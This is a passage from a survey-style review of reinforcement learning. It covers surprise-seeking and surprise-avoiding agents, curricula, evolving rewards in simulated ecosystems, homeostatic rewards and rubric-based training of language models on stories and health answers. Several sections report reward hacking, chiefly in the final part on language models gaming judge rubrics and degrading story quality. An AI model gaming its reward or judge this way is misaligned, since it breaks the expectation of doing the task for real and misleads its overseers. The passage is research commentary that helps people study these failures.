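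### Keeping the world predictable

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, proposed the opposite of curiosity. Their agent earns more reward the more familiar its situation is:

rₜ = log p(sₜ),

where p is a running estimate, from the current episode, of how likely each state is. A state with an estimated probability of 0.5 gives a reward of about −0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 gives −4.6.

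One argument is that the real world supplies plenty of surprises by itself, so an agent has to learn skills to keep its surroundings stable. For example, an agent exposed to changing weather could make its life more predictable by building a shelter. It would lose some reward at first because the shelter is unfamiliar, but it could earn that back over many calm days.

SMiRL did well in games and simulations where things go wrong if the agent does nothing. In *Tetris*, the pieces pile up unless the player clears them, and the SMiRL agent learned to avoid dying as well as an agent trained with a penalty for death did. In two scenes from the shooting game *Doom*, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding toward a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge, and another learned to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at it.

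Curious agents did badly in the same tests. In *Tetris*, they created new patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows. The curious humanoids jumped off the cliff and the pedestal, which let them fall in more ways.

The trainer still has to be careful about how an episode ends. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so if death stopped the rewards, an agent could benefit from dying early, as it could with the negative rewards that Jena and colleagues tested.

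### Hiding in a dull corner

An agent that avoids surprise may find a place where nothing happens, such as a hole in the wilderness, and stay there. Critics call this the dark-room problem. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) reproduced it in a maze where only the agent could move. The agent that minimised surprise stood still, while one that maximised surprise explored and found the exit.

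The results reversed in a large field of randomly moving butterflies. The agent that minimised surprise caught the butterflies, because a caught butterfly can't move unpredictably. The agent that maximised surprise left them alone.

Hugessen and colleagues then built an agent that chooses at the start of each episode whether to seek or avoid surprise. It favors the aim that causes the larger change, up or down, in the variety of what it sees, compared with an agent acting at random. Suppose random actions give a variety score of 10. If seeking surprise raises the score to 14 and avoiding surprise lowers it to 8, the changes are 40% and 20%, so the agent will mostly seek surprise.

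This agent found the exit in the maze, played *Tetris* up to the limit of 200 steps and caught more than half of the butterflies in the large field. But controlling the variety of what it saw did not always lead the agent to do something useful. When the field was crowded, even random movement caught many butterflies, so the agent could change more by avoiding them. It did, and its score was low.

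In a wilderness, the result would also depend on what the agent observes. Berseth and colleagues note that including or leaving out a kind of observation changes what counts as surprising. For example, an agent that can't observe its own hunger might find staying in a hole perfectly predictable until it starves.

### When novelty is dangerous

The cliff experiment contradicts the idea that curious agents generally stay alive because death is boring. RND agents also took risks in *Montezuma's Revenge*. After collecting the rewards they could reliably get, they kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such situations stay interesting because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. Losing a life could itself make the curiosity reward spike.

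*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives a theoretical version of this objection. It considers agents that are certain to approach the best possible behaviour eventually, whatever world they are in. Such agents have to keep trying everything. Under the paper's assumptions, every conceivable event, including the agent's destruction, then either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. The result concerns exploration that never ends, so it doesn't directly apply to an agent whose curiosity fades.

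Researchers usually recommend adding curiosity to a task reward rather than replacing the reward with it. In the 54-environment study, Burda and colleagues gave the game's reward a weight of 1 and curiosity a weight of 0.01, and scores improved in four of the five Atari games they tried. RND estimates the two returns separately. The curiosity return continues after the agent dies, but the task return stops. If the task return also continued, an agent could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and collect it again.

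Adding curiosity doesn't always help. When Berseth and colleagues added novelty rewards to the task reward in *Tetris* and one of the *Doom* scenes, the agents generally did much worse.

The reply is also weaker when the only task reward is 1 for every step alive. Suppose an agent is safe in a hole but has a 1% risk of dying at each step outside. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying in the hole is worth 100 and exploring is worth about 50. If the curiosity reward also ends at death, it must be about 1 per step, equal to the survival reward, before the agent will leave the hole. If the curiosity reward continues after death, about 0.5 is enough. A smaller bonus would still favour exploring when it is as safe as sitting still, but the trainer has to decide how much risk the agent should take to see something new.

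SMiRL can also be combined with curiosity, because it measures surprise within one episode, while curiosity usually measures it against everything the agent has seen. In a haunted house with pursuing enemies, the agent didn't find the safe room using SMiRL alone. With an added exploration bonus, it learned to look for the door, accepting more surprise at first in exchange for less later.

### Curricula without an outside reward

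Curiosity rewards anything new, but a trainer can also use novelty to build a sequence of tasks. In *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, Meier and Mujika (2022) train a neural network to supply the reward. Once the agent can reach the places that earn reward, they retrain the network to stop rewarding those places and instead reward places the agent reaches from them by moving randomly. The agent then trains on the new reward, starting from what it has already learned.

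They tested this in a maze with a danger zone that sent the agent back to the start. An agent moving at random would need an average of about 7 × 10²⁷ attempts to reach the far corner. Their agent reached it after about 40 rewards. The method resembles the reverse curriculum, but it spreads outward from the start and doesn't require knowing where the exit is.

In a richer world, such a sequence could go on forever without leading to anything worthwhile. Learning progress has the same weakness, since an agent can keep improving at endless small variations of one task. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) argues that agents can exploit any formula for what is interesting, and that a language model can judge better because it has learned from what people write about. OMNI first weights tasks by learning progress. A language model then labels each task as interesting or boring, given what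 the agent can already do, and OMNI multiplies the weights of the boring tasks by 0.001.

The OMNI experiment in Crafter mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting more of the same item, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. If the agent were learning all the interesting and boring tasks equally fast, the interesting ones would get 14% of the training without the language model and 99% with it. Agents trained with OMNI did better than those trained by learning progress alone. But the researchers had decided in advance which 15 tasks were interesting, so the experiment mainly shows that the language model's choices matched theirs. They also removed hunger and enemies from the game, so the experiment didn't test survival.

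Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, removed the fixed list of tasks. Their system works in a loop:

1. A language model looks at similar tasks from an archive, including ones the agent failed, and describes a new one that should be interesting and learnable.
2. A language model writes the task as code, including the world, the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. If the code doesn't run, the model gets up to five attempts to repair it.
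3. A second check compares the task with its closest relatives in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different.
4. An agent trains on the task, and a success detector decides whether it has learned it. The result goes into the archive.

For a task such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, the model can reward progress across the bridge and end the attempt when the robot falls. The system creates a success state for each task, even though the whole process has no final goal. If the reward or the success detector contains a mistake, the system could archive a task as learned when the agent has only exploited that mistake.

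### Letting a model watch the agent play

A success rate may not show how close an agent is to succeeding. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) gives an example from *StarCraft*, a strategy game in which teams of soldiers fight. One team won none of its battles, so its learnability was 0. But video of the battles showed the team gaining a clear advantage and then losing to the last enemy. A model given the video recommended more practice on the same map, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

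In their method, VIP, a small video language model receives one recorded battle, the win rate and a list of earlier tasks, and then chooses the next task. Each curriculum had 16 tasks with ten million steps of training on each. The researchers then trained the agents for another ten million steps on each of three maps that none of the curricula had used. The table shows final win rates over five runs:

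| Earlier training | 10 marines against 11 | 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VIP | 53% | 84% | 76% |
| Same model without video | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| Random tasks | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| None | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| Level Replay, positive value loss | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| Level Replay, MaxMC | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The video made a large difference on two maps and almost none on the marine map. Level Replay did worse than no earlier training, partly because it kept choosing from a narrow range of tasks. Pantè and colleagues did not test Sampling for Learnability. Agents trained from scratch with carefully tuned settings beat VIP on two of the three maps, but finding those settings for each map took about 100 times as many steps as a whole VIP curriculum.

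A game of *StarCraft* has a clear winner, and the model always received the win rate along with the video. For a survival task, the model would have to determine from the video alone whether an agent in a hole was sheltering from the cold or had stopped exploring.

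## Foragers and artificial ecosystems: changing the world or the reward

Most of the training methods so far relied on resets between attempts. A foraging animal gets no resets, and neither does a robot working in a home. Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020), in *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated foragers over one continuous lifetime and made the world easier to learn in. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, made the world harder over time and let a population of simulated creatures revise its own rewards.

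### Learning without resets

Four of Co-Reyes and colleagues' five tasks took place on a small grid, where the agent saw only the squares around it:

- **Hunting:** pick up an axe, then catch a deer.
- **Scavenging:** find food while predators give chase.
- **Salad-making:** gather lettuce and carrots, which grow in random places, and combine them.
- **Factory:** get wood and metal from workers and make an axe.

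In the fifth task, the agent had to eat green spheres and avoid poisonous red ones.

The agent received a basic reward of 100 each time it completed the task. Catching a deer is a success state, but the agent's life continued afterwards and it had to find another one. The researchers trained ten agents with each method and tested them on 100 random versions of the original task, without the help the agents had in training.

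In salad-making, agents that trained without resets solved none of the test tasks. Agents that went back to a starting state after each success, or after 200 steps, solved 12%. The agents without resets often got stuck in corners or in areas with no resources. An agent in an empty corner gets no reward whatever it does, so it doesn't learn that it should leave. A reset moves it somewhere else without requiring any skill.

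### Tame deer first

Co-Reyes and colleagues' main remedy was environment shaping, which makes the training world more helpful and leaves the reward unchanged. In the hunting task, where wary deer moved away from the agent, they added tame deer that walked toward it. Once the agent had eaten the tame deer, only wary ones were left, so the world became harder as the agent succeeded, and no teacher had to measure its success rate. In other tasks, food and ingredients appeared close to the agent at first, or factory workers came to meet it.

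A simplified calculation shows why this could help. Suppose a hunt has three stages of three steps each, and only one of six actions is right at each step. An agent acting at random gets all nine steps right about once in 6⁹ attempts, or roughly ten million. If the world first has food nearby, then an axe nearby, and so on, the agent has to discover only one stage at a time. Each stage takes about 6³ = 216 attempts, or roughly 650 for all three.

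The measured difference was much smaller than the calculated one. In the factory task, a random agent needed an average of 908 steps to earn its first reward in the ordinary world and 407 in the shaped one. On a small grid, an agent can reach the same object by many routes, so the original task is easier than calculated.

Agents trained with environment shaping still did best in the unmodified test world in all five tasks. One hunter, whose training had begun with everything close by, hunted a deer with an axe even though the two started on opposite sides of the map and were never in view together.

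Easier training worlds don't always help. In the Neural MMO competition, agents that trained with milder hunger and thirst were more likely to die in the test. The curriculum with tame deer avoids this problem because the deer disappear during training, so the agent keeps learning in the world where it will be tested. Co-Reyes and colleagues also assume in their theory that the agent keeps learning in the test world, and that each stage resembles the one before.

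Environment shaping still requires the trainer to know what would help the agent learn. A trainer who wants an agent to store food could begin with short, mild winters. The trainer wouldn't have to decide how much reward a stored berry deserves, but would have to know that winter makes storing food worthwhile.

### Where the extra rewards went wrong

Co-Reyes and colleagues compared environment shaping with two kinds of reward shaping. All the agents earned 100 for completing the task.

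| Method | Additional rewards | Training world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance-based reward | −0.01 times the distance to the next object; 1 for picking up an object | Original |
| One-time reward | 1 for picking up an object; −100 for dropping it | Original |
| Environment shaping | None, or 1 for picking up an object | Helpful at first |

A hunter trained with the distance-based reward walked to the axe and then to the deer without touching either. A hunter trained with the one-time reward picked up the axe and then stood still. In an axe-making task, another agent kept dropping the metal and picking it up again until time ran out, although only the first pickup earned a bonus.

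The comparison is less conclusive than these failures suggest. Neither reward was potential-based, so the experiment doesn't show that environment shaping is better than the kind of reward shaping that preserves the best policy. In addition, the penalty for dropping an object was as large as the reward for completing the task. An agent makes an axe by dropping one material onto the other, so if the penalty applied there too, it would have cancelled the reward for success.

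When the researchers added walls to the axe-making task, agents with the distance-based reward got trapped in corners, much like the robots that Lehman and Stanley scored on closeness to the exit. Environment shaping still worked best with the walls in place, whether or not the agents had resets.

### A world that changes by itself

A simpler change also made learning without resets possible. Co-Reyes and colleagues let the world change at random, for example by giving each deer some chance of moving to a neighbouring square at every step. They report that this raised success in the unchanging test world from 0% to 70% without resets. Success reached 95% when they also used resets.

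Random change seems to work like a mild reset. A deer may wander up to an agent that is stuck in a corner, giving the agent a chance to learn without first learning to leave. In the still version of the factory, a random agent's experience was spread as widely as if it had visited about 500 states equally often. When workers moved at random 10% of the time, the equivalent number was about 4,400.

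Agents did better when the chance of a random event was 0.1 than when it was 0.5, probably because planning several steps ahead is hard when the environment keeps changing. A curiosity bonus (RND) did not fully substitute for environmental change, as agents with the bonus still struggled in the unchanging factory.

A trainer still has to choose how much the world should change, and without a success state, the trainer has no completed test tasks to compare.

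### Creatures that inherit their rewards

The idea that a population could evolve its own rewards is much older than Bailey's study. The survey *Learning and evolution* credits Ackley and Littman, among others, with the idea that agents can evolve to produce their own reward signal from what they sense. They described their work in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1992). Others have built artificial ecosystems with no score. In the one that Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) studied, the agents' only task was to survive.

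Bailey's ecosystem starts with 100 plants and 100 creatures called Ents. Ents eat and grow, and they mate by touching each other. Each lives for at most 200 seconds, unless evolution changes that limit. All the Ents share one policy, which PPO keeps training on all their experience. The experiment ends if the whole population dies.

At each step, an Ent's reward is a weighted sum:

R = θ_food × food eaten + θ_offspring × offspring produced + θ_pain × pain + Σ θⱼ × change in possession j.

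Pain includes being bitten and dying early. Ents can give one another four kinds of possessions, one of which is coins. The starting weights were 0.3 for food, 1 for offspring, −1 for an early death and 0.3 for a coin. Coins are useless, and collecting them takes time and energy.

Each Ent inherits its weights from its mother, along with a table of how much reward of each kind an Ent should have collected by a given age. The weights change as follows:

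1. When an Ent gives birth, the software compares its total reward of each kind so far with the expected total for its age.
2. If the Ent has collected more than expected, both the weight and the expected total go up by a fixed step. If it has collected less, both go down.
3. The offspring inherits the new values. Only the weight for pain never changes.

For coins, the step is 0.0114 for the weight and 0.00113 for the expected total. Suppose a mother with the starting weight of 0.30 has earned less from coins than expected at her age. Her offspring inherits a weight of 0.30 − 0.0114 = 0.2886 and an expected total 0.00113 lower, regardless of the size of the shortfall. If every mother in a line of descent fell short, the reward for coins would disappear after 27 births.

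Under this rule, a mother who collects many coins passes on a higher reward for them, whether or not collecting them is a good idea. The average weight falls only if such mothers have fewer offspring than the others. Suppose 50 mothers beat the expected total and have one offspring each, while 50 others fall short and have two each. Then 50 newborns inherit a higher weight and 100 inherit a lower one, so the average changes by (50 − 100)/150 × 0.0114, or about −0.004. Bailey describes this as a majority vote.

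The step size matters because the totals measure reward rather than the number of coins. When the weight falls, the same number of coins gives a lower total, which makes another reduction more likely. Bailey found that when the steps were too large, the weights always went to their highest or lowest possible values.

### A harmful habit

Bailey first measured how many coins a population could survive if nothing about the Ents could change. Up to 30 coins every ten seconds did no harm, but at 50 or more the population always died out, because the Ents spent too much time collecting and too little eating and mating. In the main experiment, the supply started at 10 and rose steadily, reaching 107 after 10,000 seconds in the slower version and 150 in the faster one. A run lasted 20,000 seconds unless the population died out first.

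| What could change | Populations that survived, slower rise | Populations that survived, faster rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy and genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy and reward weights | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Policy, reward weights and genes | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Ordinary learning delayed the collapse but never prevented it. In the populations that survived by changing their rewards, without evolving genes, the weight for coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03. The Ents still picked up coins that lay in their way but no longer gave up food or mating for them.

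Bailey explains that collecting fewer coins could have earned more reward even with the original weights, because an early death carries a penalty of 1, but the Ents died out before they found this policy. The discount factor may be part of the reason. Ents act 50 times a second with γ = 0.99, so a penalty ten seconds away counts for only 0.7% of its value, and an Ent had little reason to leave a nearby coin to avoid starving later. Less discounting might have helped the populations with fixed rewards, so the experiment doesn't rule out that some fixed reward could have worked.

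A designer who foresaw the danger could also have set the weight for coins to zero, but Bailey's method did not require anyone to foresee it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *EvoRS* about language models that write and role-play. They found that even a comprehensive fixed reward system did not stay reliable during training.

### Vitamins, poisons and new objects

Bailey then gave the coins direct effects, making them "vitamins" that supplied energy and made reproduction more likely. All 12 populations survived, six with weak vitamins and six with strong ones, and the weight for coins rose to its maximum of 1. The weight for eating fell from 0.3 to 0.13 with strong vitamins and 0.04 with weak ones, and the Ents mostly stopped eating plants. They would probably have been in trouble if the supply of coins had suddenly stopped.

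When the coins acted as poisons, they took away energy and made reproduction less likely. With a weak poison and a slow rise in supply, 9 of 12 populations survived and almost stopped collecting it. With a faster rise and a poison that Bailey's results list as stronger, all 12 died out. The reward weights can change only through births, so a population has to keep reproducing long enough for harmful weights to disappear.

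In the last experiment, the Ents had never encountered coins before, and the weight for coins started at 0.001. When ordinary coins appeared, the weight stayed near zero. When vitamins appeared instead, the weight began to rise after about 2,000 seconds and reached 1 after about 15,000. Bailey reports one run of each kind, but the difference was large.

The objects were new to the Ents, but the designer had included a weight for them from the start. The method can change only the weights on its list. Bailey suggests that software could add new weights when something surprising appears, but doesn't explain how.

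The designer also supplied the starting weights, the step sizes and the fixed penalty for pain. Bailey used trial and error to find starting weights that worked, and restarted the world whenever a population died during this first stage of training, so resets were still needed to produce a population that could survive without them.

The laws of the simulated world need checking too. In an early version, a sign error gave Ents energy for moving backwards, and they quickly learned to race backwards in tight circles instead of eating. Selection by survival wouldn't have corrected this, because Ents that gained energy this way survived very well.

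The method also depends on having many creatures, some of which die, so it wouldn't suit a single expensive robot. Bailey proposes that agents without offspring could periodically replace themselves with updated versions.

### Rewarding a body in balance

Another proposal starts from what a body needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's internal state as a list of quantities, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with an ideal value. The further the quantities are from their ideal values, the larger the animal's drive D. The reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

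r = D(before) − D(after).

The same meal can therefore be worth more to a hungrier animal. Suppose the drive is the square of the food deficit. A meal that reduces the deficit from 5 to 4 gives a reward of 25 − 16 = 9, while one that reduces it from 2 to 1 gives 4 − 1 = 3. Eating beyond the ideal level gives a negative reward.

This looks like potential-based shaping with −D as the potential, but the discount factor is missing from the formula. As a result, the rewards don't cancel when the agent discounts them. Starting from a drive of D₀, they add up to

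D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The animal can't change its starting deviation, D₀, so it maximises its return by keeping every subsequent deviation small, especially the earliest ones. Keramati and Gutkin proved that seeking this reward and keeping the body stable are the same objective, provided the animal discounts future rewards.

Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the first and last values of the drive. Suppose one animal goes straight from a drive of 5 to 0, and another goes from 5 to 8 and then to 0. The first earns 5. The second loses 3 and then gains 8, so it also earns 5, even if a drive of 8 put its life at risk. With γ = 0.9, the second earns only −3 + 0.9 × 8 = 4.2.

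An agent with this reward can also learn to act before a need arises. In an earlier experiment, animals received a signal before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the temperature drop gradually disappeared. When the signal came without the alcohol, their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to prepare for the drop. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response.

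A homeostatic reward needs no success state, and it gives an agent in an empty hole a reason to leave and look for food. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies this idea to long-term feeding. But the designer has to choose which quantities matter, their ideal values and how to combine them. Yoshida, for example, chose an ideal battery level of 60. The reward would also give an agent little reason to leave a warm hole full of food.

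The reward can also be inaccurate. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals judge how much food will help them by its taste, before digesting it. Very tasty food can then seem more useful than it is, which could explain some overeating.

### Can survival be written as a reward?

Bailey argues that success in an open ecosystem has no known formula. Creatures face several problems at once, the problems change, and rewards for individuals can affect the population in ways nobody planned, so a designer can't search for the weights that maximise a known score. Survival can select good weights without anyone defining survival as a reward.

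Even the selected weights may not show why they succeeded. Bailey imagines a population whose reward for eating rises to the maximum. This might happen because heavy eaters leave less room for a competing species, rather than because the food itself gives them an advantage.

However, literal survival is easy to write as a reward. A designer could give 1 for every second in which at least one Ent is alive, which is close to how Bailey judged the experiments. This reward would be almost useless for learning because it is the same for every population that hasn't died out, and once a population has died out, no creature is left to learn from the loss. Bailey accepts that a single high-level reward might work if the Ents had many attempts, but they have only one.

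Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish two uses of reward in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. A reward can define the task, or it can provide "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it. Bailey's experiments changed the bread crumbs. The reward hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, concerns whether a reward can define the task. It holds that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number.

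Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when it is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them, and prove that a suitable reward exists exactly when the preferences meet five conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** the preferences never go round in a circle.
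- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- **Consistent discounting:** putting the same experience in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that experience.

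A count of the seconds a population is alive meets all five conditions, so survival in this narrow sense can be written as a reward. The designer would have to supply that reward, because an Ent senses only its surroundings and can't tell how the whole population is doing. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting the reward depend on what the designer observes.

More realistic goals can break the conditions. Suppose a designer wants as many Ents as possible but rejects any plan with more than a 5% risk of extinction:

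| Plan | Average population | Risk of extinction | Allowed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | 4% | Yes |
| B | 200 | 8% | No |
| C | 50 | 0% | Yes |
| Coin toss between A and C | 50 | 2% | Yes |
| Coin toss between B and C | 125 | 4% | Yes |

The designer prefers A to B, but prefers the coin toss with B to the coin toss with A. This violates the independence axiom, so no single reward expresses the goal. The designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty if the Ents die out, but would then have to decide how many Ents a given risk of extinction is worth.

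Abel and colleagues found other limits, for rewards that depend only on the agent's current state and action. Suppose an agent moves back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and has to press red in one room and blue in the other. Either room can be the red one. A reward that makes both solutions best has to make both buttons equally good in both rooms, so pressing red everywhere becomes just as good. The problem disappears if the agent's state includes the button it pressed last.

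They also proved that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several worlds but no single reward that works in all of them. This supports Bailey's worry about fixed rewards in a changing environment, though it doesn't show that survival is such a task. If coins turn into poison, a fixed reward for coins becomes harmful, but a reward for every second alive still rewards survival.

Writing a reward is trivial if the designer already knows the right action in every state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives the example of +1 for the desired action and −1 for any other. This doesn't help in an ecosystem, where the designer hopes to discover the right actions.

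Bailey's argument is strongest against the first condition, completeness, because a designer may have no settled preference between two outcomes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more generally that a single reward has no way to represent outcomes that can't be compared. In one of Bailey's experiments, where genes could change as well as rewards and the coin supply rose slowly, the surviving populations became the largest in the study. The Ents' maximum mass fell by almost half and their maximum lifespan from 200 to 118 seconds, and by the end they were collecting nearly all the coins. To reward or penalise this outcome, a designer would have to decide whether many small, short-lived Ents with a useless habit of collecting coins are better than fewer Ents without it. Bailey's method doesn't require that decision, but it also gives the designer no way to choose one outcome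 over the other.

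## Language models: training on stories and health answers

Software can check a language model's mathematics answers and code, but a story has no reference answer and no tests, so a person or another model has to judge it.

According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a reliable check must give correct verdicts, take far less work than producing an answer, and stay accurate when a model is trained to pass it. Proof checkers, program execution and the rules of a game meet all three requirements. The paper argues that human raters and judge models stop being accurate once that training is intense enough.

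### Rubrics in place of a check

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging an answer. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) describe how automatic checks worked well for mathematics and code but not for open-ended tasks, so researchers began to use rubrics for those. During training, a judge model reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. The reward is usually the combined weight of the criteria met divided by the combined weight of all the criteria.

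Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and 1 for plain language. An answer that recommends an ambulance in plain language but doesn't ask about duration earns 6 of the 8 points, a score of 0.75.

A rubric resembles Crafter's list of achievements, but Crafter's software can detect with certainty whether the agent has collected a diamond, while a judge model can be wrong about whether an answer is clear or a plot makes sense.

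The experiments below use versions of a training method called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Each such update is one training step.

### Judging a story is easier than writing one

Many people who couldn't write a good novel can recognise one. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, set out to use the same difference in language models, which researchers call the generation-verification gap. They define it with two quantities:

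- G is the average quality of a single answer from the model.
- V is the average quality of the answer that the model picks as best from N of its own attempts.

The model has a gap if V is greater than G for some N. The test used stories from two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with about four and eight billion parameters. Each model wrote several stories for a prompt, compared every pair and picked the one that won most often. A much stronger model, GPT-5.2, preferred the chosen stories to unselected ones more than half the time, even when the small model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8B model. Because GPT-5.2 judged quality, the test shows that small models can pick out stories that a stronger model prefers.

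For two attempts, the gap equals the average difference in quality between them multiplied by the judge's accuracy at picking the better one minus the 0.5 expected by chance. If two stories typically differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge picks the better one 75% of the time, the gap is 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.05.

The gap disappears if the model's stories all become equally good or if the judge can no longer tell them apart. It becomes negative if the model finds a trick that makes the judge prefer worse stories, and further training then lowers quality.

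Models aren't always better at checking answers than at producing them. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that models checked steps in difficult mathematics more reliably than they produced them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier test on factual questions that found no gap between the two abilities, and other work in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them. In its own experiments with invented facts, a gap appeared only at certain stages of the model's exposure to those facts.

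### A new criterion every 100 steps

Motwani and colleagues' method, which they call RcRL, works like this:

1. The model writes eight stories for the same prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the model, saved before training began, compares every pair of stories on each active criterion.
3. A story's reward on a criterion is the share of the other seven stories that it beats.
4. The total reward is a weighted average over the active criteria. The newest criterion has half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally.
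5. After 100 steps, the next criterion on the list becomes active.

Training begins with one criterion, whether the story follows the prompt. Plot, character and tension follow. Once these four are active, tension, the newest, has a weight of 0.5 and the other three have 1/6 each. A story that beats all seven others on tension but only two of them on each older criterion scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/7, or about 0.64. When the last of the 13 criteria, originality, becomes active at step 1,200, each older one has a weight of 1/24.

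Eight stories make 28 pairs, so judging every pair for one prompt would take about two and a half hours per criterion at the pace of BASALT's human judges.

This curriculum orders the criteria, not the tasks. The model practises on the same 200 prompts throughout. The criteria change on a fixed timetable, so no teacher measures what the model can do. The rewards couldn't guide a teacher anyway. Whenever one story wins a comparison another loses it, so the average reward in every group is 0.5, however good the stories are. The average could never reach 0.75, the threshold for the next stage in Neural MMO.

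Motwani and colleagues chose the interval of 100 steps by training models on one criterion at a time for 200 steps. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. This is a small example of reward hacking, and the curriculum is meant to switch criteria before the decline begins.

They also argue for judging each criterion separately. If a judge weighs 13 criteria equally and gives a single verdict, a close comparison carries only about 1/169 as much information about any one criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone would. This is a good argument for asking 13 separate questions, but not for introducing them gradually, since a trainer could ask all 13 from the start.

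### Results on stories and health questions

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained Qwen3-4B and one from the original. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. They also preferred it on each of six narrower questions, from 61.5% of the time for coherence to 66.5% for creativity. Longer stories had no significant advantage.

Throughout training, GPT-5.2 judged stories on a test called FictionBench. The curriculum-trained model's win rate against the original model kept rising past 1,000 steps and reached about 75% by step 1,300. With a fixed rubric, the win rate levelled off between 55% and 65% within a few hundred steps. These figures are averages over five runs.

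After training, the 4B model's win rate against larger models in the same family also rose, from 12% to 40% against Qwen3-8B and from 2% to 28% against Qwen3-14B.

The fixed-rubric model's stories were more repetitive than the original model's, and some contained strings of meaningless symbols. The curriculum-trained model's stories were less repetitive than the original's. Claude 4.5 Opus chose them over the original's in 59% of direct comparisons, but when it scored each story separately, their average was slightly lower, at 40.0 out of 100 compared with 40.8 for the original's.

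For health questions, Motwani and colleagues used another 13 criteria, such as factual correctness and avoiding unsafe advice, and added one every 50 steps. They tested the model on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with a rubric for each. The model's score improved by 14.6% on the full test and by 25.4% on a subset where several medical professionals had confirmed the criteria. With a fixed rubric, the gains were 8.3% and 7.5%.

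The 13 criteria came partly from HealthBench's rubrics, so the model's training covered much of what the test scores. No human experts compared its health answers with the original model's.

### Separating the curriculum from the comparisons

RcRL differs from ordinary rubric training in two ways, since it adds criteria gradually and compares answers in pairs. Motwani and colleagues tested several combinations. The story columns show win rates against the original Qwen3-4B, and the last two show gains in HealthBench score:

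| Training method | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 | HealthBench | HealthBench, confirmed criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rubric, separate scores | 57.5% | 61.1% | +8.3% | +7.5% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise | 69.6% | 68.2% | – | – |
| Curriculum, separate scores | 55.7% | 61.4% | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| Curriculum, pairwise | 73.9% | 69.3% | +14.6% | +25.4% |

Pairwise comparison accounted for most of the improvement on stories. Adding it to the curriculum raised the FictionBench win rate by 18 points. The curriculum added only four points when combined with pairwise comparison, and had hardly any effect without it.

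The results were reversed on health questions, where the curriculum produced nearly all of the gain even when the judge scored each answer separately. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can score a criterion such as "lists the side effects" consistently without comparing two answers, whereas the quality of a plot is hard to judge in isolation.

Other measures give mixed results for stories. The curriculum raised the pairwise version's score from 1,195 to 1,577 on Creative Writing v3's own rating, which also draws on comparisons with other models. On a third writing test, the pairwise version scored 82.0 without the curriculum and 80.9 with it. The curriculum also kept the model's word choices more varied, which could matter more in long runs.

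The order of the criteria seems unimportant. Motwani and colleagues arranged them as a writing teacher might, from the basics to style and originality. Three random orders gave FictionBench win rates of 74%, 80% and 81%, all at least as good as the planned order's. On Creative Writing v3, the same three orders gave 51%, 62% and 72%. This spread is much larger than the one-point gain from adding the curriculum to pairwise comparison, so that gain could easily be due to chance.

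The human annotators compared the full method only with the untrained model. Their judgements are good evidence that the training worked, but they don't show that the curriculum was responsible.

### Measuring how far a judge was fooled

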